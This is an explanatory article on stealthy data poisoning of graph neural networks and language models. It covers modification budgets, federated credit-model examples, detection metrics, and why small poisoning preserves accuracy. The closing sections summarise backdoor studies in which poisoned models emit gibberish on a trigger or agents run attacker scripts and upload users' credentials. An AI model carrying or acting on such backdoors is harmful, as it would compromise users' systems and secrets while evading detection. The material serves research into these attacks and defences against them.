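# Stealth in data poisoning: small modifications, normal accuracy and detection

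## Data poisoning, graph data and collaborative learning

Data poisoning means altering training data so that the model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. This works, within limits, because a machine-learning model learns its rules from examples. The earliest known attack dates from 2006, according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025). Researchers fed misleading network traffic to a program that generated signatures for recognising computer worms. Others have since poisoned spam filters, image classifiers, language models and models trained on medical and financial tables.

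Attackers have good reason to make only small changes to training data. If a model plainly misbehaves, its owner retrains it, and if some of the data look odd, somebody removes them. It is harder to say whether small changes protect the attacker, especially when the data form a graph or when several organisations train one model without being able to see each other's records.

*Backdoor Attack on Vertical Federated Graph Neural Network Learning* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates both complications with a lender, an online shop and a social network that have many customers in common and want to predict who will repay a loan. The lender has transaction records and knows who defaulted in the past, the shop knows what people buy, and the social network knows who is friends with whom. Privacy law and commercial secrecy keep them from pooling this data, so they train a credit model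 jointly while each keeps its own.

### Poisoning and its three aims

Suppose the shop is dishonest. It could edit some purchase records before training, which would be data poisoning. Or it could behave honestly throughout training, then falsify one applicant's record when the lender requests it to make a prediction. NIST calls this kind of test-time manipulation evasion. It changes only the prediction for the falsified record, because the model stays the same. Poisoning changes the model, so it can also affect customers whose records nobody touched.

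An attacker can also combine data poisoning with an attack after training. *Query-Efficient Adversarial Attack Against Vertical Federated Graph Learning* (Chen, Mu and colleagues, 2024) describes a malicious party that first edits its training data so that the joint model relies more heavily on that party. After training, the party alters a single connection of the person or item it wants the model to get wrong.

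A poisoner may have one of three aims. The first is to lower overall accuracy until the model is useless to everyone. NIST gives the example of a spam filter that starts to block legitimate mail after being trained on spam stuffed with words from legitimate mail. The second is to make the model misclassify a few chosen targets, such as three particular borrowers, while treating everyone else correctly. The third is to plant a backdoor, a learned link between some pattern (the trigger) and an output the attacker chooses. For example, the trigger might be an odd combination of purchases that makes the model approve any applicant who has it. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally.

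*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of the field, separates these aims partly by when the attacker has to act. An attacker who wants to lower overall accuracy or hit chosen targets only has to tamper with training data, whereas one using a backdoor must also place the trigger in the input later. NIST calls backdoors the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training and test data. The method of Chen and colleagues seems to be an exception, since it uses both and has no trigger.

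How stealthy an attack can be also depends on its aim. An attack on overall accuracy usually shows up in the figures that any competent owner monitors, as NIST points out, because the attacker wants those figures to drop sharply. Preserving normal accuracy only makes sense for an attacker who wants to affect chosen targets or plant a backdoor.

### Graphs and the models that read them

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. In the credit example, each customer is a node and each friendship is an edge. Two tables hold the data. The feature matrix X has a row for each customer and a column for each attribute, such as monthly spending. The adjacency matrix A has a row and a column for each customer, with a 1 where two customers are friends and a 0 elsewhere. A poisoner can change entries in either table or add invented customers.

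Graph neural networks classify a node from its own features and those of its neighbours. The version that most of the experiments on this subject use, the graph convolutional network, comes from Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. With two layers it computes

Z = softmax( Â · ReLU( Â X W₀ ) · W₁ ), where Â = D^(−1/2) (A + I) D^(−1/2).

Adding the identity matrix I to A makes each customer their own neighbour, so that their own features count. The diagonal matrix D holds each customer's number of connections, including the self-connection. Multiplying X by Â replaces each customer's row with a weighted sum of their own row and their friends' rows. This is close to an average, and the weight between customers i and j is 1/√(dᵢdⱼ), where dᵢ and dⱼ are their connection counts. W₀ holds learned weights that mix the columns, and ReLU sets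 negative numbers to zero. The second layer repeats the averaging with new weights W₁, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities for each class.

Suppose a customer has three friends, each of whom also has three friends. All the counts are 4, so each of the four rows enters with weight 1/4. If one of those friends had fifteen friends instead, that friend's count would be 16 and the weight would fall to 1/√(4 × 16), or 1/8. After two layers, the prediction also depends on friends of friends. An edit to one customer's purchases therefore affects the predictions for people nearby, and a single false friendship adds someone else's entire row of features to the sum. Neither effect occurs in an ordinary table, where a model scores each row separately.

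Public credit graphs with three real owners are hard to find, and researchers mostly experiment on much simpler data, such as Cora, a graph of 2,708 machine-learning papers. An edge means that one paper cites another, and the features record which of 1,433 dictionary words appear in each paper. The task is to sort the papers into seven subjects. Kipf and Welling trained on 20 labelled papers per subject, tested on 1,000 others, and classified 81.5% of them correctly.

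Published edge counts for Cora differ. The copy distributed by Télécom Paris has 5,429 directed citations. *Block Model Guided Unsupervised Feature Selection* (2020) ignores direction, so two papers that cite each other share one edge, and counts 5,278 edges, which gives the average paper about four neighbours. The Télécom Paris copy also contains 49,216 word uses, or roughly 18 per paper, so the feature matrix is almost entirely zeros. Ten extra words would be less than 1% of the dictionary but would lengthen a typical paper's word list by more than half.

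Cora has flaws too. *Dimensional Reweighting Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019) reports that it contains 32 duplicated papers and that 42.3% of its papers have the name of their own class among their word features. Results on a graph this small and clean may not carry over to a lender's customer base.

### Training one model without pooling the data

Federated learning lets several parties train one model without sharing their data. Google uses it for word prediction on its phone keyboard, and the Chinese bank WeBank uses it for credit rating of small firms, according to *SoK*, a review and benchmark of poisoning in federated learning (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The two main forms differ in how the data are divided among the parties, which determines what a defender has to examine.

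In horizontal federated learning, the parties hold different records with the same features. For example, five lenders might have different customers but store the same columns of data about them. In each round, a central server sends the current model to all five lenders. Each lender trains the model on its own customers' data and sends back an update, which is the change in the model's parameters. The server combines the updates, in the simplest case by averaging them, and the next round starts from the resulting model.

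In each round, the server receives an update from each lender, which is one long list of numbers. It never receives customer records or labels, and it cannot observe how a lender did its training. Zhang and colleagues trace the danger of poisoning to this limited visibility. A dishonest lender can alter its records, or it can leave them alone and tamper with the training or the update, which the literature calls model poisoning.

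The lender, the shop and the social network are in a different position, because they hold different features of the same customers. This is vertical federated learning. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning*, set out how it runs. The lender, which has the labels, is the "active party" and does the server's work; the shop and the social network are "passive parties". Before training, the three match their customer lists with a cryptographic procedure that identifies the customers they share. A round then goes as follows:

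1. The lender picks a batch of customers and sends their IDs to the other parties.
2. Each party runs its own data on those customers through its own local model. The output for each customer is an embedding, a vector of numbers that means nothing to a human reader, and the party sends it to the lender.
3. The lender joins the embeddings end to end, feeds them to a "top model" that makes the prediction, and compares the prediction with the true label.
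4. The lender adjusts the top model. It also sends each party a gradient, which tells that party how the error would change if the numbers in its embedding moved. The party uses the gradient to adjust its local model.

Here the lender receives one vector per customer from each party. It never receives the purchases or friendships behind the vector, or the other parties' local models and the updates to them. *From Federated Learning to Federated Neural Architecture Search* (2020), a survey, describes the server in horizontal federated learning as aggregating models, and the server in vertical federated learning as calculating the loss or collecting features. A check designed to compare parties' model updates therefore cannot be used in the vertical case unless somebody changes the protocol.

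After training in the vertical arrangement, the top model still needs an embedding from every party for every prediction, so a dishonest shop that has planted a backdoor can also supply the trigger. The lender cannot easily remove the shop because, according to Zhao and colleagues, removing one party typically means rebuilding the whole system from scratch.

Researchers disagree about how much the shop would know. Chen and colleagues assume the attacker can see the labels of the training nodes and the probabilities that the joint model returns. Yang and colleagues assume an attacker who has learned the labels of only a few customers, four in their main experiments. Zhao and colleagues argue that a passive party is not entitled to any labels and may not even know what the model predicts. They conclude that none of the attacks they reviewed is feasible under that assumption. The assumption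 may be too strict for the credit case, since a shop that signs a contract with a lender can probably guess what the lender wants to know, although it would find it much harder to guess which customers defaulted.

The experiments also simplify by dividing the data artificially. Cora did not come from several owners, so researchers split it themselves. Chen and colleagues divide the word columns at random among the parties and give every party all the edges, while Yang and colleagues divide the edges as well.

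### Measuring the attack and the detector

Clean-task accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that a model classifies correctly. Suppose a lender sets aside the unaltered records of 1,000 past customers for testing. A model trained on unpoisoned data classifies 900 of them correctly and a poisoned model 894, so accuracy falls from 90% to 89.4%. Probably no one would notice the difference. When Yang and colleagues repeated their own attack on Cora with a graph convolutional network, accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points.

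If 50 bad risks apply for a loan with the trigger in their shop records and the poisoned model approves 45, the attack success rate is 90%, the number of successes divided by the number of targets. This rate needs a baseline because a model trained on clean data might also have approved some of the 50. Chen and colleagues report such a baseline for their method. In a two-party experiment on Cora, a standard technique for altering one edge at test time succeeded on 17% of targets when the training data was clean and on 52% when the attacker had poisoned it, so the poisoning added 35 points.

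The other two numbers, the true-positive rate and the false-positive rate, describe a detector. Suppose the lender screens 10,000 customers' embeddings, and the shop has altered 100 of them. The detector flags 80 of the 100, a true-positive rate of 80%. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 unaltered ones, a false-positive rate of 5%. Both rates usually rise together as the lender makes the detector more sensitive. They don't show what share of the alarms are real, which falls when the attack is small. Here, 80 of the 575 alarms are real, about one in seven. If the shop had altered only 10 embeddings and the detector had the same rates, 8 of roughly 508 alarms would be real, or one in 63. Each altered embedding would be as easy to flag as before, but an investigator would have to check many more alarms to find each one.

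### The claim about small changes

Chen and colleagues choose which features to alter by looking for those with the most influence on the model, and they say that narrowing the manipulation in this way reduces both its effect on normal tasks and the risk of detection. Similar reasoning is common wherever people write about stealthy poisoning. It contains two claims:

- **Accuracy:** small changes to the training data leave the model's performance on ordinary inputs almost as it was.
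- **Detection:** small changes are less likely to be caught.

Data poisoning can be stealthy in one sense and not in another. If the shop enters a purchase total of minus one million for twenty customers, the model's accuracy may not change, but the simplest check for impossible values finds all twenty. If a clerk at the lender reverses the repayment labels of several thousand customers at random, the model gets worse, but each record looks normal on its own because all kinds of people sometimes default.

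Both claims also depend on how their terms are defined. "Small" can refer to the number of features or edges changed or to a distance, and a change can be small by one measure and large by another. "Caught" is meaningful only when the test is specified. An attack can also do harm while leaving normal accuracy almost unchanged. In the invented example, the model that lost 0.6 points of accuracy also approved 45 of the 50 bad loans.

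## How the size of a manipulation is measured

Researchers who study these attacks set a modification budget, which limits how much the attacker can change. The limit can be a number of edges, a share of edges, a number of features per node, a number of records or a distance. Many papers call an attack unnoticeable simply because it stays within its budget, so the choice of limit affects which attacks count as unnoticeable.

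### Counting edges

Write A for the original adjacency matrix and A′ for the altered one. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, state the usual limit as

‖A′ − A‖₀ ≤ 2Δ.

The symbol ‖·‖₀ stands for the number of nonzero entries, so the left side counts the cells in which the two matrices differ. Δ is the number of edges the attacker may add or delete. It is multiplied by 2 because friendship has no direction. If customers 3 and 8 are friends, there is a 1 in row 3, column 8 and another in row 8, column 3, so one edit changes both cells. Chen and colleagues set Δ = 1 for the test-time part of their attack because their graphs have so few edges.

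This factor of two is easy to overlook. In *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) write that a 5% budget allows 798 changes on Cora-ML, a dataset related to Cora, with 2,810 papers. Chen and colleagues list 7,981 edges for that graph, and 5% of 7,981 is 399, so the figure of 798 appears to count matrix cells. Chen and colleagues give Cora's average degree (the number of neighbours per node) as 2.00, about half the true figure, because they count each edge at only one of its ends.

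Many papers state the budget as a percentage of the graph's edges, which *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) calls the attack rate. A rate of 5% on Cora, which has 5,278 edges, allows 263 edits. Some papers take the percentage of a smaller total. Gosch and colleagues use half the sum of the degrees of the nodes under attack, while *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) uses the number of edges that touch those nodes. If an attack targets a tenth of Cora's nodes, and these have an average number of neighbours, 5% allows about 26 edits by Gosch and colleagues' formula and about 50 by the one in *EvA*.

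### Counting features, records and triggers

For features, the usual limit applies to each node separately:

‖X′ᵢ − Xᵢ‖₀ ≤ γ · d.

Here Xᵢ is node i's row in the feature matrix, d is the number of features and γ is the fraction of features that the attacker may change. Chen and colleagues try values of γ from 0.01 to 0.1. On Cora, γ = 0.05 allows 71 word changes in each edited paper, which is enough to give a typical paper about five times as many words as before.

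A limit per node also doesn't restrict how many nodes the attacker edits. Changing 71 words in each of Cora's 140 labelled training papers would alter 9,940 cells. Changing 71 words in all 2,708 papers would alter 192,268 cells, almost four times the number of word uses in the dataset, yet no paper would exceed its 5% limit. Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, therefore set two budgets, one for each node and one for the total across all nodes.

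Another common measure is the number of poisoned records, or their share of the training set. The share depends on which total is used, so seven falsified papers are 5% of Cora's labelled training papers but 0.26% of all its papers. The count may also be more informative than the share, because with language models the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs seems to stay nearly constant as the training set grows.

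A backdoor is also measured by the size of its trigger. In a table, this is the number of features the trigger occupies. In a graph, it may be the number of nodes and edges in a small planted subgraph. A ten-word trigger in seven papers changes at most 70 cells, fewer than γ = 0.05 permits in one paper. This count excludes the changes needed later to place the trigger in the inputs.

| Budget | Limit | What it permits on Cora |
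|---|---|---|
| Edge count, Δ = 1 | 2 matrix cells | 1 edge out of 5,278 |
| Edge share, 5% | 0.05 × 5,278 | 263 edges, anywhere in the graph |
| Features per node, γ = 0.05 | 0.05 × 1,433 | 71 words in every edited paper |
| Poisoned share of labelled papers, 5% | 0.05 × 140 | 7 papers |
| Ten-word trigger in 7 papers | 10 × 7 | at most 70 matrix cells |

Some authors combine edges and features in a single budget. Wang, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks for Graph Classification*, require that

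‖A′ − A‖₀ + ‖X′ − X‖₀ ≤ Δ

for each graph the model has to classify. If the edges have no direction, an edge costs 2 and a changed feature costs 1. These prices have little to do with effect. On Cora, a false edge brings all of another paper's words into the average, about 18 of them, for the price of two changed words.

### The same edge in different neighbourhoods

One edge is half the neighbourhood of a customer with two friends. If the attacker adds a false third friend, a graph convolutional network combines the customer's own row with three friends' rows, so one of the four rows is false. For a customer with 100 friends, one row in 102 would be false.

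A budget for the whole graph does not account for this difference. With 263 deletions, an attacker could remove every link from about 130 papers that have two links each. Gosch and colleagues found that attacks under such a budget do concentrate their edits. They ran test-time attacks with budgets of 10% and 25% on Cora-ML, where most nodes have fewer than three neighbours. Most of the nodes that the model then misclassified had received more edits than they originally had neighbours.

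A second suggested limit for a node with dᵢ neighbours is ⌊dᵢ/2⌋ edits, which is half the number of neighbours, rounded down. A node with two or three neighbours can then gain or lose one edge, and a node with ten can gain or lose five. The limit allows no edits to a node with a single neighbour, which helps the defender because such nodes are common and easy to attack.

The extra per-node limit reduced the damage only slightly. On Cora, a graph convolutional network classified 79.9% of unaltered test papers correctly. A 10% edge budget lowered this to 59.1% without the per-node limit and 60.8% with it. At 25%, the figures were 44.1% and 47.9%. The two attacks used somewhat different search methods, so the comparison is not exact, but most of the damage evidently did not require rewriting any node's whole neighbourhood.

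A per-node limit on edits cannot replace a limit on the total. If every paper in Cora could change half its links, the attacker could make up to 2,639 edits, equal to half the edges in the graph. Researchers who try to prove that a prediction will hold under attack therefore tend to set several limits together. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (2025) uses a total edge budget, a separate edge budget for each node and a limit on changes to node attributes. *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (2025) looks for the largest total budget under which no permitted edit changes a node's predicted class. Both let the attacker alter only a listed set of "fragile" edges.

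### Distances, and an attack that touches everyone

Counting works well for words that are present or absent and for edges that exist or don't. For amounts of money it misses how far each number moved, so researchers use distances. Suppose the dishonest shop adds $100 to one customer's spending, or else $10 to the spending of each of 100 customers. Four common measures compare the two edits differently:

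| Measure | $100 for one customer | $10 for each of 100 customers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of changed entries (L0) | 1 | 100 |
| Sum of the changes (L1) | 100 | 1,000 |
| Square root of the sum of squares (L2) | 100 | 100 |
| Largest single change (L∞) | 100 | 10 |

The L2 distance over a whole matrix is called the Frobenius norm, written ‖·‖_F. The two edits have the same Frobenius norm, although one leaves a single odd record and the other a hundred ordinary-looking ones.

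A distance also needs a scale. *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (2026) measures changes as a share of each input's normalised range. In a test on a model of a 24-node electricity grid, the method could prove 54.5% of nodes safe against changes of up to 2% of the range. At 5% it could prove only 2.2% safe, and at 10% none, though a missing proof does not mean that an attack exists. Both 2% and 5% sound small, so a reader could not tell from the percentages alone that the guarantee nearly disappears between them.

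For data made up of zeros and ones, each changed entry adds exactly 1 to the sum of squares, so the squared Frobenius norm equals the number of changes. Mafi and colleagues use this to replace a hard counting problem with an easier one about distances. They look for the feature edit that shifts a model's outputs the most when its squared norm can be at most B. To make the problem solvable they leave out the ReLU steps. An edit ΔX then changes the output of an L-layer network by Â^L ΔX W, where  is the averaging matrix of the graph convolutional network and W is the product of the layers' weights. The worst edit is

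ΔX* = √B · (v / ‖v‖) · w₁ᵀ, with vᵢ = √dᵢ.

In this formula, dᵢ is node i's connection count, including its connection to itself, and w₁ is the combination of features that the weights respond to most strongly. The attack splits into a part that depends only on the graph and a part that depends only on the weights, which is the "separation" in the title. The attack shifts each node's features in proportion to the square root of the node's connection count.

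The square root comes from the averaging. Most patterns of change shrink when the network averages neighbours, because increases and decreases partly cancel. The pattern v does not shrink:

Âv = D^(−1/2)(A + I)D^(−1/2)v = D^(−1/2)(A + I)1 = v,

where 1 is a column of ones. No pattern grows under the averaging, so none can do better than this one.

On Cora, a budget of B = 100 equals the squared norm of 100 changed words, or 0.2% of the words in the dataset. The edit is small by this measure, but the formula spreads it over every node (all 2,708 papers). A paper with three neighbours moves by 0.17 and one with fifteen by 0.35, whereas changing a whole word would move a paper by 1. When Mafi and colleagues applied an attack with this norm to an ordinary trained network, its accuracy fell from 82.7% to 16.0%.

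The attack would also be easy to catch on Cora, because its columns should contain only zeros and ones and a check for any other value would flag the altered papers. It would be harder to see in columns that already contain fractions. Mafi and colleagues also tried a version for zero-and-one data, which ranks whole-word changes by the same formula and makes the highest-ranked ones. This version favours well-connected papers, so limiting the number of changes concentrates the attack on those papers, while limiting the norm would spread it out. The proof assumes the attacker can edit every node, and it covers only the simplified network without ReLU.

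### Whether a few edits leave the meaning unchanged

Budgets of this kind come from research on images, where a small distance usually means that a person sees the same picture before and after the change. Nobody can confirm by looking that an altered graph of several thousand nodes still means the same thing, but researchers often assume that it does if the change is small. For example, *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (2025) requires an altered graph to stay semantically close to the original, and measures closeness by the number of edited edges or features.

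Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, tested the assumption on artificial graphs, for which they could calculate the right answer. Each graph had 1,000 nodes in two classes. Any two nodes had a 0.63% chance of a link if they were in the same class and a 0.15% chance if they were not. This gave a node about three neighbours from its own class and slightly fewer than one from the other, which resembles Cora. Every node also had 21 numerical features, drawn from two overlapping bell curves, one for each class. A parameter, K, set the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. At K = 0.1 the features reveal almost nothing about the class, and at K = 5 they nearly always identify it.

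The researchers wrote the rules for generating the graphs, so they could work out which class was more likely for any node, given its features and links. No classifier can do better on average than one that always picks the more likely class. For each value of K, they made ten graphs and sampled 1,000 new nodes for each graph. They then linked each new node to a few nodes of the opposite class and checked whether this optimal classifier's prediction changed.

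Each link from a node to a class multiplies the odds that the node belongs to that class by 0.63/0.15, or 4.2. If a node's features give no information about its class, three neighbours in its own class and one in the other give odds of about 18 to 1 in favour of its own class. Two false links to the other class make the odds even, and a third makes the other class more likely.

The table shows the share of nodes whose most likely class changed. In the last column, the attack could add up to two more edges than the node had neighbours.

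| K | Best accuracy from features alone | 1 edge | 2 edges | 4 edges | Degree + 2 edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50.8% | 14.3% | 35.9% | 76.5% | 100% |
| 1 | 68.4% | 9.1% | 25.7% | 66.6% | 99.4% |
| 2 | 83.4% | 4.4% | 14.1% | 47.0% | 80.5% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 1.9% | 6.2% | 25.7% | 51.7% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 3.4% | 9.1% |

A few edits therefore preserve the meaning when the features are enough to identify the class, but often change it when the model also needs the graph, which is the main reason to use a graph neural network. These percentages describe edits chosen to mislead, with every new link going to the wrong class, so random edits would change fewer answers.

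The experiment also produced the opposite error, in which the most likely class changed but the trained network's prediction did not. Gosch and colleagues call this over-robustness. In a conventional test, it counts as successful resistance to an attack. With K = 0.5 and as many false links as the node had neighbours, over-robustness made up 30.3% of the measured robustness of a graph convolutional network. This fell to 20.9% when the network was combined with label propagation, a method that spreads known labels along the edges. Under a stronger attack, the figure for the network alone was 11.4%.

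A manipulation can change the "meaning" of data, in the sense of what the data is evidence for, while the facts stay the same. If the social network invents three friendships between a reliable borrower and people who defaulted, the borrower is no less likely to repay. But even a perfect analyst with only the altered data would now expect a default, and the lender cannot reasonably demand more of its model. Resisting such an edit requires information from outside the altered graph, such as an older copy.

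An attack can change a graph substantially while preserving its overall statistics. Some researchers require attacks to preserve the degree distribution, which is the number of nodes with one neighbour, two neighbours and so on. Gosch and colleagues point out that an attacker can replace the links i–j and u–v with i–v and u–j, leaving each of the four nodes with as many neighbours as before. Enough of these swaps can turn a graph whose links mostly join similar nodes into one whose links mostly join dissimilar nodes, without changing the degree distribution.

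It is uncertain how far these results apply to real data. Jo and colleagues note that the method needs an optimal classifier, which researchers can write down for artificial graphs but not easily for real ones. The evidence from Cora-ML is indirect. Gosch and colleagues took papers that originally had a single neighbour and linked them to papers from one other class. The median paper kept its predicted class after more than ten added links. They suspect that the predictions that were hardest to change are over-robust, but they have no way to check what the correct classes would have been.

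### Editing features and editing edges

Editing one node's features also affects nearby nodes. Mafi and colleagues measured this effect on 40 papers from the Cora dataset that a two-layer network had classified correctly. Changing five words in the target paper caused the network to misclassify 23.0% of them, and changing five words in the target's neighbours instead caused it to misclassify 19.0%.

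An edge edit adds a row to an average or removes one. It also joins or separates two neighbourhoods and changes the connection counts that set the weights of the existing links. Its effect depends heavily on its position. Akhondzadeh and colleagues point out that flipping an edge too far from the target to enter the calculation uses up budget without affecting that target.

Chen and colleagues prefer to edit features during training. They consider this subtler because it alters only some of a node's features, whereas a new edge brings in all of a neighbour's. On Cora, how the two compare depends on γ. If a typical paper with four neighbours gains a fifth, the new neighbour's 18 words enter the first average with a weight of about 1/6, which adds roughly 3 words' worth. At γ = 0.01 the attacker can add 14 words to the paper's own row, where the weight is 1/5, which also adds about 3 words'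 worth. At γ = 0.05 the feature edit adds about 14 words' worth to the average. By this rough measure, a feature edit is no smaller than a false edge at the bottom of Chen and colleagues' range and several times larger in the middle. They choose which words to edit, so equal amounts may have different effects.

Even a small change may be one that a real attacker cannot make. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), a survey, warns that many attacks assume a freedom to rewrite arbitrary edges that real adversaries may not have. In a citation graph, a researcher controls the text and reference list of their own paper but cannot delete another researcher's citation. In a social network, a member can send friend requests, but other members have to accept them. Mafi and colleagues describe a shift in research towards attacks that add new nodes, because altering existing edges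 is often impractical. An attacker who creates a fake account can choose its features and outgoing requests.

In collaborative learning the limits are different, because the attacker may own the database. The dishonest shop can rewrite any purchase record it holds without persuading anyone, and the social network can do the same with its friendship records, but neither can change the other's data. Which could do more harm depends on what data the credit model relies on. Wang and colleagues argue that identity data and loan history matter more than graph structure in credit models, and in the three-party example the lender holds the loan history.

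## Why small modifications leave normal accuracy almost unchanged

The belief that small changes barely affect normal accuracy rests on three premises. Altering a few records can move the average training loss only slightly. In a graph, an altered record affects only the records near it. And a large model has enough capacity to learn an extra rule for rare inputs without losing what it has learned about common ones. Each premise holds under certain conditions, which some attacks violate.

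### A limit on the training loss

A model's loss on an example measures how wrong its prediction is. Suppose the loss always lies between 0 and B, and an attacker replaces a fraction ε of the n training examples. For any fixed model f, the average loss then changes by

L_poisoned(f) − L_clean(f) = (1/n) Σ [ℓ(f, new example) − ℓ(f, old example)],

where the sum runs over the εn replaced examples. Each bracket lies between −B and B, so the average moves by at most εB. If a wrong answer costs 1 and a right answer costs 0, falsifying 7 of Cora's 140 labelled papers changes a given model's training error by at most 5 percentage points.

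The weakness is in the words "fixed model". Poisoning works by making training choose a different model. The bound still limits that choice to some extent. Let f* be the model with the lowest loss on the clean data and f̂ the one with the lowest loss on the poisoned data. Then

L_clean(f̂) ≤ L_poisoned(f̂) + εB ≤ L_poisoned(f*) + εB ≤ L_clean(f*) + 2εB.

If training finds the best fit, the poisoned model fits the clean training data almost as well as any model could. But this guarantee covers only the training examples, and accuracy depends on new ones. A graph network for Cora with 16 units in its middle layer has about 23,000 weights and learns them from 140 labelled papers. Many different settings of the weights fit those 140 papers but give different predictions for the other 2,568. A small amount of poison can change which setting training reaches while barely changing the training loss.

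A bound on loss also does not bound accuracy. Most classifiers minimise the cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the right class. This loss has no upper limit B, because it grows indefinitely as p approaches zero. When the model is nearly undecided, a tiny change in loss can change its prediction. With two classes, a fall in p from 0.51 to 0.49 adds only 0.04 to the loss but turns a right answer into a wrong one.

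Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) studied what happens after retraining in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*. If the loss varies smoothly and the clean model sits at a well-defined minimum, the model's parameters shift in proportion to ε. Because the loss on clean data is flat at that minimum, it rises only in proportion to ε². Cutting the poison by a factor of 10 would then cut this rise by a factor of 100, while the εB bound would fall only by a factor of 10.

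Their language models did not behave this way. The models had 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on web text mixed with poisoned documents, with larger shares of poison than attackers normally use. Each was compared with a matching model trained without poison. On clean text, the increase in perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word) was roughly proportional to εᵃ. The exponent a was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and training time.

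Halder and colleagues suggest rare, highly informative examples as a possible reason. When a model has seen only a few clean examples of something, one poisoned example can outweigh them. In one setting of a simplified regression model that they solve exactly, the exponent a is 1 when clean data are ample and 0.5 when they are scarce relative to the number of parameters. Cutting the poison a hundredfold therefore reduces the harm a hundredfold with ample data but only tenfold with scarce data. Cora, with 140 labelled papers and 1,433 features, looks more like the scarce case, although the theory does not cover graphs.

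### How far an edit travels in a graph

If the weights stay fixed, changing the words of one paper can alter a two-layer network's predictions only for papers within two links of it. The average Cora paper has about four neighbours, and if each of those has three others, the edit can affect 1 + 4 + 12 = 17 papers, or 0.6% of the graph. The true average is higher because a paper's neighbours are more likely to be well-connected papers. For a hub with 100 neighbours, each with three others, the edit could affect 401 papers, or 15%.

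An edit also has less effect on papers more links away. If every connection count is 5, a changed word has a weight of 1/5 × 1/5, or 1/25, in the average for a paper two links away. For most of the 17 papers, that is probably too little to change the predicted subject.

This protection runs out even when the percentage of modified edges is small. A false link affects the neighbourhoods of both papers it connects, or about 34 papers by the same estimate. Eighty false links, 1.5% of the edges in Cora, would reach every paper if their neighbourhoods did not overlap. At the common budget of 5%, the limited reach of each edit hardly restricts the attacker.

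Retraining removes the limit. The network uses the same weights for every paper, so an edit that changes the weights can change the prediction for any paper in the graph, however far it is from the edit.

### Learning a rule for rare inputs

The third premise explains how a model can carry a backdoor and still do its normal job. Suppose a credit model computes the score w·x + t·z, where x holds a customer's ordinary features and z is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. For a customer without the trigger, t·z is zero for any t, so training can raise t enough to fit the poisoned records without changing any ordinary prediction. The rules in a neural network are not separated this cleanly, but a large network has enough spare parameters to do something similar.

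If this is right, adding clean data should do little to dilute the poison, because clean records that lack the trigger cannot contradict the rule. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reported evidence of this in language models. The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, scattering 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, so that the model would learn to write gibberish whenever it met the trigger.

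One hundred poisoned documents were not enough to implant the backdoor, but 250 were enough for models of all four sizes, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poison made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's, or about one part in 600,000. The models wrote normally without the trigger. After the trigger, the perplexity of their output rose by more than 200, and a rise of 50 already means visibly degraded text.

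In a separate experiment, the team trained Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. The poisoned model scored within 1 percentage point of the original on eight standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and within 0.6 points on seven of them. At first, phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes caused the switch too, but further training on clean text soon corrected this.

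Gibberish is easy to teach a model, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Further training on clean data weakened the German backdoor, and the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant removed the team's pretraining backdoors.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned the pretraining text of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then used only clean data to train them as agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor, which made an agent download and run an attacker's script, survived the clean training when 0.1% of the pretraining text was poisoned. When the trigger was a company's name in an ordinary file path, the largest agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. The poisoned agents never issued it on a separate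 set of ordinary command-line tasks. Before the agent training, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

However, that 0.1% came to about 500,000 documents. In a single training run with 2,500 documents and a rarer kind of trigger, the command appeared on only 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20% for the same trigger at the full 0.1%. So 250 documents may be enough to make a model produce gibberish, but that number does not apply to every behaviour an attacker might want.

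*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) studied fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. The backdoor made agents upload the user's credentials whenever the system date was in 2026. The researchers varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately across 161 training runs. No agent learned the backdoor with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when 750 made up 49% of the data. Above about 1,000, most did. As in the 2025 study, whether the backdoor was learned depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data.

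The share of poisoned examples did affect how well the backdoor stayed hidden. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, the backdoor fired on no more than 2% of ordinary requests in 31 of the 36 models that had learned it. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, this was true of only 7 of 27. The clean examples did not remove the backdoor, but they taught the models not to apply it to ordinary requests.

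### An attack that lowers accuracy with few edits

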